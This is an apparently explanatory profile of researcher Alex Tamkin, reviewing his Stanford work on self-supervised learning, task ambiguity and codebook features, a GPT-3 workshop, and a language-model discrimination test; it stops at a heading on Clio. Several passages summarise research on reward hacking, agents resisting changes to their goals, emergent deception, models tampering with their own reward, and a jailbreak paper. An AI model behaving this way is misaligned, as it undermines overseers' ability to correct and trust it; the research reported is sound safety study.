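# Alex Tamkin: from Stanford doctoral research to the study of AI use at Anthropic

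## Who is Alex Tamkin, and how did he come to Anthropic?

Alex Tamkin is a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He finished a PhD in computer science at Stanford in 2023, and most of his work since then has been about how people use AI systems and how that use affects them. Outside the field, he is probably best known for four projects: a test for discrimination in the decisions of language models; Clio, a system that summarises what people do with Claude without analysts reading their conversations; the first studies of the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the work people use Claude for; and a 2026 experiment on how AI help affects learning to code. Much of this research relies on data that almost nobody outside Anthropic can see, which is largely why economists and journalists read it. It also means that Anthropic's staff are describing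 the effects of their own company's product, so it matters which claims are Tamkin's, which are Anthropic's, and which papers he led.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out written tasks. Most of that learning is self-supervised, meaning that the model learns by solving tasks made from the data itself, such as filling in a missing word, without anyone labeling the examples. The same method works on images, molecules or sensor readings. In 2021 a large group at Stanford that included Tamkin proposed the name "foundation model" for any model that developers train on a large and broad set of data and then adapt to many different tasks. Language models are the most familiar kind.

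### Stanford

Tamkin seems to have been at Stanford since his undergraduate degree. According to *Alex Tamkin*, a page on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, he took his bachelor's degree in computer science there and did several research internships and a software engineering internship at Google. The page is a weak source (it still lists him as a doctoral student), but his earliest papers are consistent with it. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists three from 2019, all written with Stanford professors. He worked with James Landay on a gesture interface for drones, and with the linguists Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, among others, on networks that learn to combine modules for understanding language. With Emma Brunskill he worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Their paper dealt with policies that do well on "conditional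 value at risk", the average over the worst outcomes rather than over all of them.

Noah Goodman, who studies human cognition as well as AI, co-wrote most of Tamkin's papers from April 2020 on. He also supervised Tamkin's dissertation, *Foundation models for the real world* (2023), which is about making such models work on more kinds of data and handle vague requests. Tatsunori Hashimoto and Jurafsky sat on the committee. Tamkin also held an AI Fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded a good deal of AI safety research.

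Tamkin moved from this work to a job studying AI's effects on society through a side project that began in the autumn of 2020.

### The GPT-3 workshop

In May 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, then its latest language model. The paper alarmed Deep Ganguli, at the time research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Hayden Field's (2025) profile of Anthropic's societal impacts team for The Verge. The results showed no sign of levelling off with scale, and Ganguli began to imagine where five more years would lead. That October, researchers from OpenAI, the institute and other universities met to discuss the model under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report remarks but not who made them.

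*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) is a write-up of the discussion. Tamkin and Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI, contributed equally, and their co-authors were Ganguli and Jack Clark, previously OpenAI's policy director. Clark then went to Anthropic and recruited Ganguli, who, according to his own page, started and leads the societal impacts team there. Tamkin later joined that team.

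The write-up presents the opinions of unnamed participants. Its four authors are responsible only for selecting those opinions and for a closing list of research questions.

The participants were most struck by how much scale alone had done. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 1.5 billion and 40 gigabytes for the otherwise similar GPT-2. The larger model could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. One participant thought the improvement with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected it to continue. They disagreed about whether the model understood anything. Some wanted evidence that it grasped cause and effect, or that it could handle inputs designed to fool it. Others doubted that the question mattered, and brought up a player who won the French Scrabble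 championship without speaking French. A more practical worry was the size of what one discussant called the model's "capability surface". Because GPT-3 accepts any text as input, nobody can list in advance everything it will do, let alone check all of it for safety.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, so it could restrict how they used the model. Participants did not expect this control to last long, since developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. They widely agreed that developers at the frontier should use that time to set norms for the field. In discussing bias, however, some said that companies like OpenAI lack the standing to make such decisions for society and should not aim to. Tamkin and colleagues report both views without reconciling them. The views are partly compatible, since a lab can publish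 good practice on safety testing without deciding what counts as offensive. But a lab that filters its model's output, or picks the people who rate its answers, is making that kind of decision whether it wants to or not.

The guess about the lead was fairly accurate. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Clark and others at Anthropic, cited the workshop report. It also cited Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, two Chinese models larger than GPT-3.

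The discussion of misuse was mostly about disinformation. One sceptic pointed out that photography and Photoshop had raised the same fears and had already made people more wary, and that human writers might remain cheaper for propagandists. Others thought automation would be much cheaper, and everyone wanted the costs measured. Participants also raised the longer-term prospect of text that is highly persuasive on any topic, and of fakes that nobody can detect from the content, which would leave online platforms dependent on metadata.

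GPT-3 also showed racial, gender and religious biases. The participants suggested nine possible remedies, including changes to the training data, feedback from human raters and a set of bias tests before release, but considered none of them a cure. Human feedback raises the question of who should give it. Content filters can work against the groups they are meant to protect, for instance by blocking a slur that those groups have reclaimed. Bias is also hard to remove from a general-purpose model, because people normally judge bias in a particular use.

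Several of the questions left open in 2020 resemble Tamkin's later work. One participant asked which metrics could show whether language models benefit society, and the others agreed that this was important and hard. Another suggested that giving many sectors access to a model would provide an early signal of social change. The closing list of questions includes whether models could request clarification when they are unsure. Tamkin worked on that last problem at Stanford, and Clio and the Economic Index are attempts at the other two. The questions came from many participants, so it would be an overstatement to call this a plan.

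### An early statement of risk

In August 2021, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report that introduced the term "foundation model". Tamkin was the sole author of its section on training and self-supervision and contributed to several others. The section on AI safety and alignment, which he wrote with Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx, is the fullest early statement of risk published under his name. Unlike the workshop report, it presents its authors' own views.

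For a decade, safety researchers had worked mainly on reinforcement learning agents, which pursue a reward. Such an agent may find an unforeseen and harmful way to score well ("reward hacking"), and it has an incentive to stop anyone from changing its goal. Foundation models seem different because developers train many of them only to predict the next piece of data. But the authors argue that goals can come in through the data. A large body of text contains people using words to get what they want, and a model that predicts persuasive writing well may have to acquire a general ability to argue. They also give the example of a robot that learns by imitating videos of people, including boxing matches, and then tries to knock out its operator.

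A language model also learns to predict documents whether or not they are true, while users may want only true or helpful text. Later training methods could create more problems. Many agents learning together in a rich simulated world might develop deception and strategic planning because those skills help them succeed. People may also be unable to judge the work of very capable models at all.

A more immediate problem was finding out what existing models could do. People can use them in countless ways, and abilities appear unexpectedly with scale. The ability to steer a model through its prompt, for example, was barely visible in GPT-2. Even with one model and one task, results depend on how the prompt is written. GPT-3 became dramatically better at addition once people put commas in the numbers. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone may yet find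 a prompt that works. This point has the firmest evidence in the section, and it applies to any attempt to certify a model as harmless because it failed a test of a harmful ability.

Tamkin and his co-authors see at least two ways models could cause outright catastrophe. One is correlated failure. If operators build the same model into weapons, power supply and the failsafes meant to protect them, a single flaw can make them all fail at once. The other is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. Institutions might use models they cannot interpret to maximise profit or GDP, much as some recommender systems already maximise engagement even though this increases polarisation.

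The argument from correlated failure seems the stronger of the two. It is specific to foundation models, and it requires no assumption about the model's goals, only that many institutions rely on the same model. But it includes no estimate of how often they would use one model in both a system and its backup. The section is conceptual and reports no experiments, so its claims are cautious. It mentions that models of the time "may be far from posing such risks", and it describes the catastrophic risks as more speculative than misuse or security failures, though far greater in magnitude. It ends with a call for better forecasts of capabilities, new alignment methods, and coordination among states, laboratories and businesses.

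### Joining Anthropic

The best estimate is that Tamkin joined Anthropic in spring 2023, but the evidence is not conclusive. Field reports that Esin Durmus joined the societal impacts team in February 2023 as its first hire after Ganguli, so Tamkin cannot have been on that team earlier, though he could have held another role at the company. Saffron Huang, whose nonprofit approached Anthropic about a joint project that March, remembers the team having three members during the collaboration: Ganguli, Durmus and Tamkin. The first paper DBLP lists by Tamkin with Anthropic colleagues dates from June 2023, and by August he was fifth of seventeen authors on a study of how language models generalise from their training data.

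One detail in the profile suggests an earlier date. According to Field, Kunal Handa, later a colleague, was a graduate student studying how babies learn concepts when he noticed that Tamkin was asking similar questions about computers at Anthropic and sent him a cold email. But Handa and Tamkin already had a joint paper out with Goodman in December 2022. Either Tamkin was at Anthropic in 2022 or, more probably, the anecdote combines two events, and Handa first wrote to Tamkin when Tamkin was a student at Stanford, then later joined him at Anthropic. Neither the profile nor Tamkin's site explains how he got the job, though the report he had written with Ganguli and Clark may have helped.

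According to Anthropic's *societal impacts* page, the team "studies how AI affects people, both individually and collectively". At first it tested models before release and tried to guess how people would use them. Once many people were using Claude, the team found that it knew very little about how they actually used it, which led to Clio. By December 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people.

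Besides his research papers at Anthropic, Tamkin lists Claude Artifacts on his website among the projects he has "started or (co)led". The phrase doesn't specify how much of the work was his. Artifacts is a window beside the chat where Claude puts a document, code or a small working app, so that the user can look at it and ask for changes. Tamkin says the industry has widely adopted the idea, and OpenAI and Google have both introduced similar side panels called Canvas.

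The author lists are more exact about his part in the papers, though in machine learning the last name is often a supervisor's.

| Work | Year | Tamkin's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* | 2023 | first of nine |
| *Clio* | 2024 | joint first, with Miles McCain |
| *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* | 2025 | joint first, with Kunal Handa |
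| *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* | 2025 | first of two, with Peter McCrory |
| *How AI impacts skill formation* | 2026 | second of two, after Judy Hanwen Shen |
| *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* | 2023 | fifth of seventeen |
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | 2024 | sixth of seven |
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | 2024 | ninth of fourteen |

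He also contributed to *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, two of Anthropic's best-known papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Other people led both projects, and he appears well down the author lists. The researchers broke a language model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The interpretability paper he led, *Codebook Features*, came out of his work with Goodman.

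### The alignment team

According to Field, Tamkin moved to Anthropic's alignment team in late 2025 to work on new ways of understanding the company's systems and on making them safer for users. On its *Alignment* page, Anthropic describes the team's job as understanding the risks of AI models, finding ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless", and shaping Claude's persona.

The move kept Tamkin close to his earlier research. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* is about models that tamper with their own reward, which is close to the reward hacking he had written about in 2021. He also co-authored *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which describes a way to get past a model's safety training. He was listed as a mentor when Anthropic set up a programme for outside researchers who wanted to move into AI safety, with projects to be chosen in March 2025.

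The latest public record of his role also comes from that programme. Anthropic named him as a potential mentor for the groups starting in May and July 2026, alongside alignment researchers such as Jan Leike and Sam Bowman, and again in a later posting for July 2026 and beyond. It is less clear what he has been working on, as no alignment paper from 2026 seems to list him as an author. His January coding experiment with Shen belongs to his earlier line of research, which others have since taken up. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), for example, studies the same problem with logic puzzles.

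### In public

Tamkin does little public commentary. He posts on X (@AlexTamkin) and Bluesky, mostly threads explaining new papers, plus some advice to PhD students and, in earlier years, remarks on GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E. In November 2021 he was a guest on the AI research podcast The Gradient. He has occasionally worked directly on policy. In June 2023 he published a paper with Risto Uuk and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez that compares four ways of defining a "general purpose AI system". Tamkin lists talks on the first Economic Index study at the American Enterprise Institute, the SXSW festival, the University of Chicago, and the IMF and World Bank, but doesn't say which of the study's fifteen authors gave them.

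The Verge's profile quotes Tamkin only once. When Field asked what made the work difficult, several members of the team said they had more ideas than time, and Tamkin mentioned "more coordination costs" now that they were ten times the size they had been two years before. He presumably meant the company, since the team had only grown from three people to nine.

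## What did his research at Stanford show?

Tamkin's dissertation addressed two obstacles to using foundation models outside the lab. The first was that researchers had developed the training methods mainly for text and photographs, and it was unclear how well these would suit other data, such as genomes or factory measurements. His papers show that simple, general training methods can help with a dozen very different kinds of data, but they don't show how to tell in advance which method will work. The second obstacle was that people with real problems seldom specify exactly what they want. His papers show that a model can often work out what a user means from a few well-chosen examples or questions. All the models he tested are now obsolete, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the scores.

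### Learning from any kind of data

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning that works well on images. It trains a network called an encoder to turn each picture into a list of numbers. The training program makes two distorted copies, or "views", of every picture, perhaps one cropped and one with altered colours. The encoder must then give two views of the same picture similar numbers, and views of different pictures dissimilar ones. For a matching pair of views $i$ and $j$, the method SimCLR minimises

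$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s_{i,k}/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two lists of numbers, the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how heavily the closest wrong matches count.

The encoder learns to ignore whatever the distortions change, so people have to design them carefully. Altering the colours of a photograph trains the encoder to recognise a car whatever its colour. But a chest x-ray has no colours to alter, and cropping a scan may remove the one spot that matters. Researchers had spent years refining distortions for photographs but had nothing comparable for most other kinds of data.

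Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, gave this job to a second network, the viewmaker. It takes in an example and some random noise, and outputs changes to add to the example. The noise makes it produce a different view each time. The two networks learn in alternating steps, with the encoder adjusted to lower the loss above and the viewmaker adjusted to raise it. Because the viewmaker could raise the loss by wiping out the picture, a fixed budget caps the total change. The budget that worked best on photographs, 0.05, allows an average change of 5% of the brightness range per pixel value. The viewmaker can spread this change thinly across the picture or concentrate it in one small patch.

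On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a simple classifier using the encoder's output was right 84.5% of the time with the learned views and 86.2% with SimCLR's hand-designed distortions. On eleven other image tasks, the learned views did better on five and worse on six. Random noise of the same strength reached only 52% on CIFAR-10, so the learned views' accuracy depends mostly on the contest between the two networks. The near-tie with SimCLR is surprising because a viewmaker cannot crop and resize, which earlier research had found to be the most important distortion for photographs. Cropping presumably helps because the parts of a photograph belong together. When Tamkin and his co-authors replaced the four quarters of each picture with quarters from other pictures, the learned views did better than SimCLR's distortions, 68.8% to 63.3%.

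The gains were larger on other data. On seven speech tasks, learned views beat the best existing distortions by 9 percentage points on average, and accuracy at recognising spoken digits rose from 64% to 93%. On recordings from wearable sensors, where the task is to tell whether someone is cycling, running or jumping rope, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 91.3%. But these baselines were easier to beat than SimCLR, and the sensor baseline used distortions taken from speech research. The gains partly reflect how little work anyone had put into the alternatives, though the method is meant for data where this is the case.

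Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With labels from only one participant, ordinary supervised learning on the sensor data reached 58% accuracy and the pretrained encoder reached 75%. Supervised learning did better when labels were available from all seven participants in the training data, with 97% accuracy to the encoder's 91%. Someone still has to choose the budget. The best value for the sensors was ten times the best value for photographs, and accuracy fell to 9% when the sensor value was quadrupled.

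A viewmaker adds small amounts to numbers, so it cannot directly distort text, which consists of discrete words. To develop methods that work on any kind of data, the field first needed a common test. Tamkin (2022) argued in *Are Universal Self-Supervised Learning Algorithms Within Reach?* that researchers tend to stick to popular kinds of data because borrowing a familiar labelled dataset is much easier than getting to know a new one. To provide a common test, Tamkin, Liu and colleagues (2021) assembled datasets from seven domains in *DABS*: photographs, English text, multilingual text, speech, chest x-rays, wearable sensors, and images with captions. An entrant trains a separate model in each domain but must use the same learning task, main network and way of adapting it to labelled tasks throughout. Only a small front end, which converts each input into a sequence of vectors, may differ.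 A program that detected the type of data and switched methods would defeat the purpose. To discourage this, *DABS* relies on good faith and on the later addition of new domains.

Tamkin and his co-authors also introduced two methods. e-Mix blends two examples and trains the network to place the blend near both, in proportion to their shares. ShED shuffles some of the pieces of an input and trains the network to spot which ones moved. Both usually beat an untrained network of the same design, but their gains were often modest compared with those of the best specialised methods. e-Mix, which is based on work on images, did better on photographs, while ShED, which is based on a method for text, did better on English. They write that pretraining seemed to hurt performance on captioned images, but their own scores show a small gain.

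Tamkin, Banerjee and colleagues extended the benchmark to twelve domains in *DABS 2.0* (2022) and worked with specialists to choose scientific and engineering data. They kept ShED and added masked autoencoding, which hides part of the input and trains the model to fill it in. A third method, Capri, generally did worse and failed to train on two domains. They tested each method with 15%, 50% and 85% of the input hidden or shuffled, which took more than 500 runs on 57 datasets. The table shows the average score in each domain, mostly as a percentage correct, using the best of the three settings.

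| Domain | No pretraining | ShED | Masked autoencoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10.1 | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| English text | 42.3 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Multilingual text | 58.1 | 64.0 | ran out of memory |
| Speech | 24.9 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Chest x-rays | 68.1 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Wearable sensors | 69.8 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Captioned images | 50.1 | 52.3 | 51.4 |
| Bacterial genomes | 22.4 | 25.6 | 39.0 |
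| Proteins | 29.9 | 36.8 | 32.2 |
| Satellite images | 62.3 | 61.5 | 86.3 |
| Semiconductor wafers | 77.7 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| Particle physics | 54.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 |

The dissertation's claim about twelve domains holds in the sense that at least one method helped in each. But the best gain ranges from 24 points on satellite images to 2 on captioned images, where both tasks are yes-or-no questions and a score of 52% is hardly better than guessing. Picking the best setting after seeing the results also makes the methods look better than they are. On the wearable sensors, ShED scored 65 with half the input shuffled, below the untrained network, but 85 with either less or more shuffling. The low score looks more like a result of unstable training than of anything particular to sensors.

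Tamkin and his co-authors found no clear pattern for choosing a method and setting in advance. A biologist with a new kind of data would still need some trial and error, but would have a short list of things to try. They also acknowledged that twelve domains are few, and that masked autoencoding is not quite universal, since it needs one kind of loss for text and another for continuous data. Other groups were pursuing the same goal. Meta AI's *Data2vec 2.0* (2022) learned from images, speech and text, the three best-studied kinds of data.

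### Working out what the user wants

Suppose a model learns from red squares, all labelled A, and blue circles, all labelled B. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both fit these examples. For a blue square, however, the colour rule gives B and the shape rule gives A, and the training data doesn't show which is correct. Adding one labelled blue square to the data would show this, while adding a thousand more red squares would not.

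Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether a model can find the examples that clarify what it is meant to learn. In active learning, the model picks which examples from an unlabelled pool a person should label. Here it picked those on which it was least confident, meaning that its most probable answer had the lowest probability. One dataset showed land birds and water birds, with 95% of each on the matching background, so a model could easily learn to recognise water instead of birds. The model favoured the mismatched pictures, such as a land bird over water. It was 11 points more accurate than a model that received random examples, and it needed a fifth as many labels to match that model's final accuracy.

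The saving was smaller on photographs from wildlife cameras (1.8 times fewer labels), on pictures of people among trees or buildings (1.6 times) and on Amazon reviews (1.3 times). On tumour tissue and satellite images, active learning did no better than random choice, or did worse, perhaps because these images look so unlike the photographs the model had trained on.

Choosing examples this way helped pretrained image models, but it brought no benefit or did harm in models without pretraining. Tamkin and his coauthors suggest that pretrained models represent features such as bird type and background more separately, which makes the odd combinations easier to notice. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity could tell the four combinations of bird and background apart 40% of the time with pretraining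 and 31% without, compared with 25% for guessing. *Plex* (2022), a separate study of reliability in large pretrained models, supports the main finding. It also found that such models were good active learners, with label savings of roughly 20 to 30%. The method still needs a person to give accurate labels, and it cannot request labels for kinds of examples that the pool lacks.

Language models face the same problem in a less visible form, because a prompt often contains only two or three examples. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) describe an employee who wants a model to write commands for creating cloud storage. Both examples in the prompt are for people with Japanese names, and both put the storage in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards, and the examples leave unclear whether her storage should also go in Japan or somewhere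 that seems to match her name. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the storage in Japan and sometimes moved it, and moved it far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. In a long command, the change might go unnoticed. Adding one example with a name of the same origin nearly eliminated the error.

For a controlled test, Tamkin and his co-authors wrote simple sentences that each had two features. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions an animal and an outdoor place. Only one of the features determined whether a sentence was labelled X or Y. In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences in which either feature could have determined the label, along with an instruction that either named the relevant feature or withheld it. When the instruction named it, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Only OpenAI's two largest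 models trained on human feedback came close.

In the second experiment, the instruction never named the feature, and 96 people and the models had to infer it from up to twenty examples, seeing the right answer after each. text-davinci-002 clearly beat the people but fell well short of an ideal reasoner. Neither size nor feedback training was enough on its own. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model without feedback training did poorly, and so did the small models with it. Tamkin and his co-authors warn against calling the result superhuman, because the participants may have become tired or distracted. text-davinci-002 also struggled to state most of the rules it was following.

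In the most informative experiment, Tamkin and his coauthors took the large model that had no feedback training, trained it further on just 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks, and tested it on the other two. It then did as well as text-davinci-002. A control version, trained on similar examples without the ambiguity, did not improve. This suggests that models can learn to handle ambiguity as a general skill, and that the usual practice of removing ambiguity from training data may prevent this. But every test involved only two possible rules, and a real request can have many more interpretations.

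In all of this work, the user still had to supply examples. A language model can also create new examples instead of choosing from an existing pool, or ask the user directly about their preferences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tried both approaches with GPT-4 in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Belinda Li of MIT and Tamkin contributed equally, and their co-authors were Goodman and MIT's Jacob Andreas. Tamkin did the work at Stanford, although the paper lists him at Anthropic.

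The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics on which people differ: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes, asking each of them either to judge invented cases, to answer yes-or-no questions or to answer open questions. Others described their preferences in writing or, for the articles, labelled existing ones. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases and was scored on the probability it gave to the answer the person chose.

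Questioning beat the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, but the study was too small to establish a statistically significant difference on the bread question. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring.

In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu. People do not always know their own rules until they see a case. GPT-4's predictions on this task were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information at all.

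Li and colleagues checked whether the questioning had changed people's opinions and found no sign that it had. They warn that a few answers may reveal more about a person than the person intends, and that users may trust a model too much after a conversation with it. They also note that software design and legal or medical decisions involve far more edge cases than anything they tested.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on which Tamkin was one of two senior authors, starts from the observation that language models struggle to ask informative questions and to judge their own uncertainty. In the system it describes, a language model first identifies the relevant features. A statistical method then chooses the question whose answer would be most informative, and the language model puts that question into ordinary words.

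### Reading and steering a network

His last Stanford project falls outside both strands. A network's internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated things, so it is hard to say what the network is responding to. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added a codebook, a learned list of vectors, to each part of the network they modified. The codebook replaces each internal state $a$ with the sum of the $k$ entries most similar to it, $\sum_{i \in S} c_i$, where $S$ is the set of chosen entries. The three then trained the network further to work under this restriction. Each entry is either on or off, so a researcher can collect the passages that switch it on, guess what it stands for, and test the guess by switching the entry on.

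The first test used number sequences from an artificial system with 100 states. The network had only 128 neurons in each of the layers studied, yet its codebooks developed separate entries for the states, and even for particular digits within a state. These entries detected states with an average precision of 97%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's entries with another's made the network predict as though the system were in the other state, which is good evidence that the entries cause the network's behaviour.

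In language models, some entries responded to months of the year, others to names beginning with B or to football. When the entries for dragons were switched on in a small story-writing model, the share of its stories that mentioned dragons rose from 2.5% to 65%. Switching on the entries for fire raised mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the same method raised mentions of football from 7.5% to 95%. One topic usually needs several entries, from 4 to 18 in these tests, so it is a simplification to trace a behaviour to a single entry. The percentages come from a word-based check for whether a text mentioned the topic, so they don't measure the quality of the writing.

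Tamkin and his coauthors call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for some versions. The story model predicted the next token (a word or part of one) correctly 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the same model without codebooks. Adding codebooks to the Wikipedia model, which had 410 million parameters, lowered its accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The loss was much larger in the version of the number-sequence model that they examined most closely, which could use only one codebook entry at a time. Only 64% of the steps it generated were valid, down from 97%. Allowing 128 entries at once brought this back to 96%, but a state made of 128 parts is harder to interpret.

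Tamkin and his co-authors tested steering only for topics, and left style, sentiment and the logic of a text for others to study. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same period, had similar aims but used a different method, dictionary learning, which trains a separate description of a network's activity and leaves the network itself unchanged. The model therefore loses no accuracy, but the description only approximates what happens inside it. Anthropic used this approach again in *Scaling Monosemanticity* in 2024.

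## How did he measure discrimination by language models and what people use them for?

Tamkin led both projects, which used language models to do work that would have taken people far too long. In one, the models wrote thousands of test cases for discrimination, and in the other, called Clio, they read a million conversations. The discrimination test found that Claude 2, Anthropic's model in 2023, favoured women, non-binary people and people who are not white, and disfavoured older people. Later studies have mostly found a similar bias in newer models, but its size depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Clio showed that people used Claude mainly for coding, writing and research, and it exposed gaps in Anthropic's safety systems.

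### A test for discrimination

Economists look for discrimination in hiring by sending employers pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Such audits are slow and only work for decisions that someone is already making. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wanted to test language models in uses that did not exist yet, so they had a language model come up with hypothetical decisions to test them on.

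The model listed 96 topics on which someone might want a yes-or-no decision about a person. For each, it wrote a paragraph describing a case, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. A "yes" had to benefit the person, such as by granting a loan or a visa. The researchers read all 96 cases and removed 26, including any that mentioned children, since filling in the blanks could have produced "a 90-year-old child". The other 70 range from mortgages, parole and organ transplants to refunds and whether to go on a date.

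The researchers then filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five racial categories, which gave 9,450 prompts. In a second version, they used a name, such as Jalen Washington, to suggest race and gender instead of stating them. They asked Claude 2 to answer each prompt with yes or no and recorded the probability $p$ it gave to "yes".

The discrimination score compares this probability with the one for a baseline person, a white man of 60:

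$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{baseline}}}{1-p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A score of zero means no discrimination, and a positive score means that the model favours the group. In an invented example, a model gives the baseline man a 0.80 chance of getting a loan and gives a woman who is otherwise identical a 0.85 chance. The odds rise from 4 to about 5.7, and the score is the difference between their natural logarithms, about 0.35. With the same score, a 50% chance would become about 59%. The researchers used log-odds because plain probabilities can hide favouritism when nearly everyone gets a yes and a favoured group has little room to do better. They estimated the scores with a regression that lets the effect of age, race and gender differ from one decision to the next.

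Claude 2 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and less likely to answer yes for people over 60. This held for most of the 70 decisions. Emotional wording made the effects larger and a dry list of facts made them smaller, but neither changed their direction. When only a name suggested race and gender, the effects were much smaller, though still statistically significant for every group except Black people. Tamkin and colleagues could only guess at the cause. The people who rated Claude's answers during training may have had different preferences from the median American voter, or training against racism and sexism may have overcorrected.

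Adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of the effect. The two most effective additions were a statement that discrimination is illegal and an instruction to decide as if the personal details, supposedly included because of a technical quirk, had been removed. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15, a difference that would turn a 50% chance into 54%. A model that gave everyone the same answer would score zero, so the researchers also checked how much the decisions had changed otherwise. The correlation with the original decisions was about 0.92. This doesn't show that the decisions were good, because the invented cases have no right answers.

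Tamkin and colleagues take no side on whether developers should correct a model's tendency to favour historically disadvantaged groups, and describe their prompts as a "dial" that others can set. But they neither endorse nor permit automated use of language models for high-stakes decisions. They argue that a good score on their test is not enough to justify such use, and that having a person check the output is not enough either, because people tend to defer to machines. They also think governments and societies should influence these choices instead of leaving them to individual firms.

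### Do the results hold up?

The prompt fixes have held up less well than the test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025; Marks works at Anthropic) tried four anti-bias instructions, one of them from the 2023 paper, on models including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The instructions worked in simple hiring cases. But when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

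The 2023 paper had listed its short, paragraph-long cases as a limitation. But its dataset was useful for a different fix. Karvonen and Marks used it to find the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender. Neutralising those patterns kept the gaps below 2.5%, even in the realistic cases.

The results can also depend on how a test signals who the person is. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through names, dialect, earlier chats or an explicit label. Switching between these cues changed the answers more than switching between Black and white users did. Names produced little or no average gap between the races, while labels and dialect often produced one,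 though not always in the same direction. This fits the difference between labels and names in Tamkin's results. Since a real loan application seldom states the applicant's race, his smaller, name-based scores are probably the better guide to how models would treat real applicants.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) provide the broadest evidence on newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most also favoured women. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black-sounding names by 0.7 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender.

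Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed between model generations, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Claude 2, from the same year, already showed the opposite bias in Tamkin's test. So did GPT-3.5 in *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), where it became more favourable to African Americans and women when prompts explicitly stated the person's background. Some careful tests find no significant bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the applicants' names.

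All of these studies rely on requests that researchers made up. Marsh (2026) points out in *We Need Google Trends for AI* that a harmful answer matters little if nobody asks the question, but one that appears 1% of the time could matter a great deal if millions of people ask. Judging the risk to society therefore requires knowing what people really use the models for.

### How Clio works

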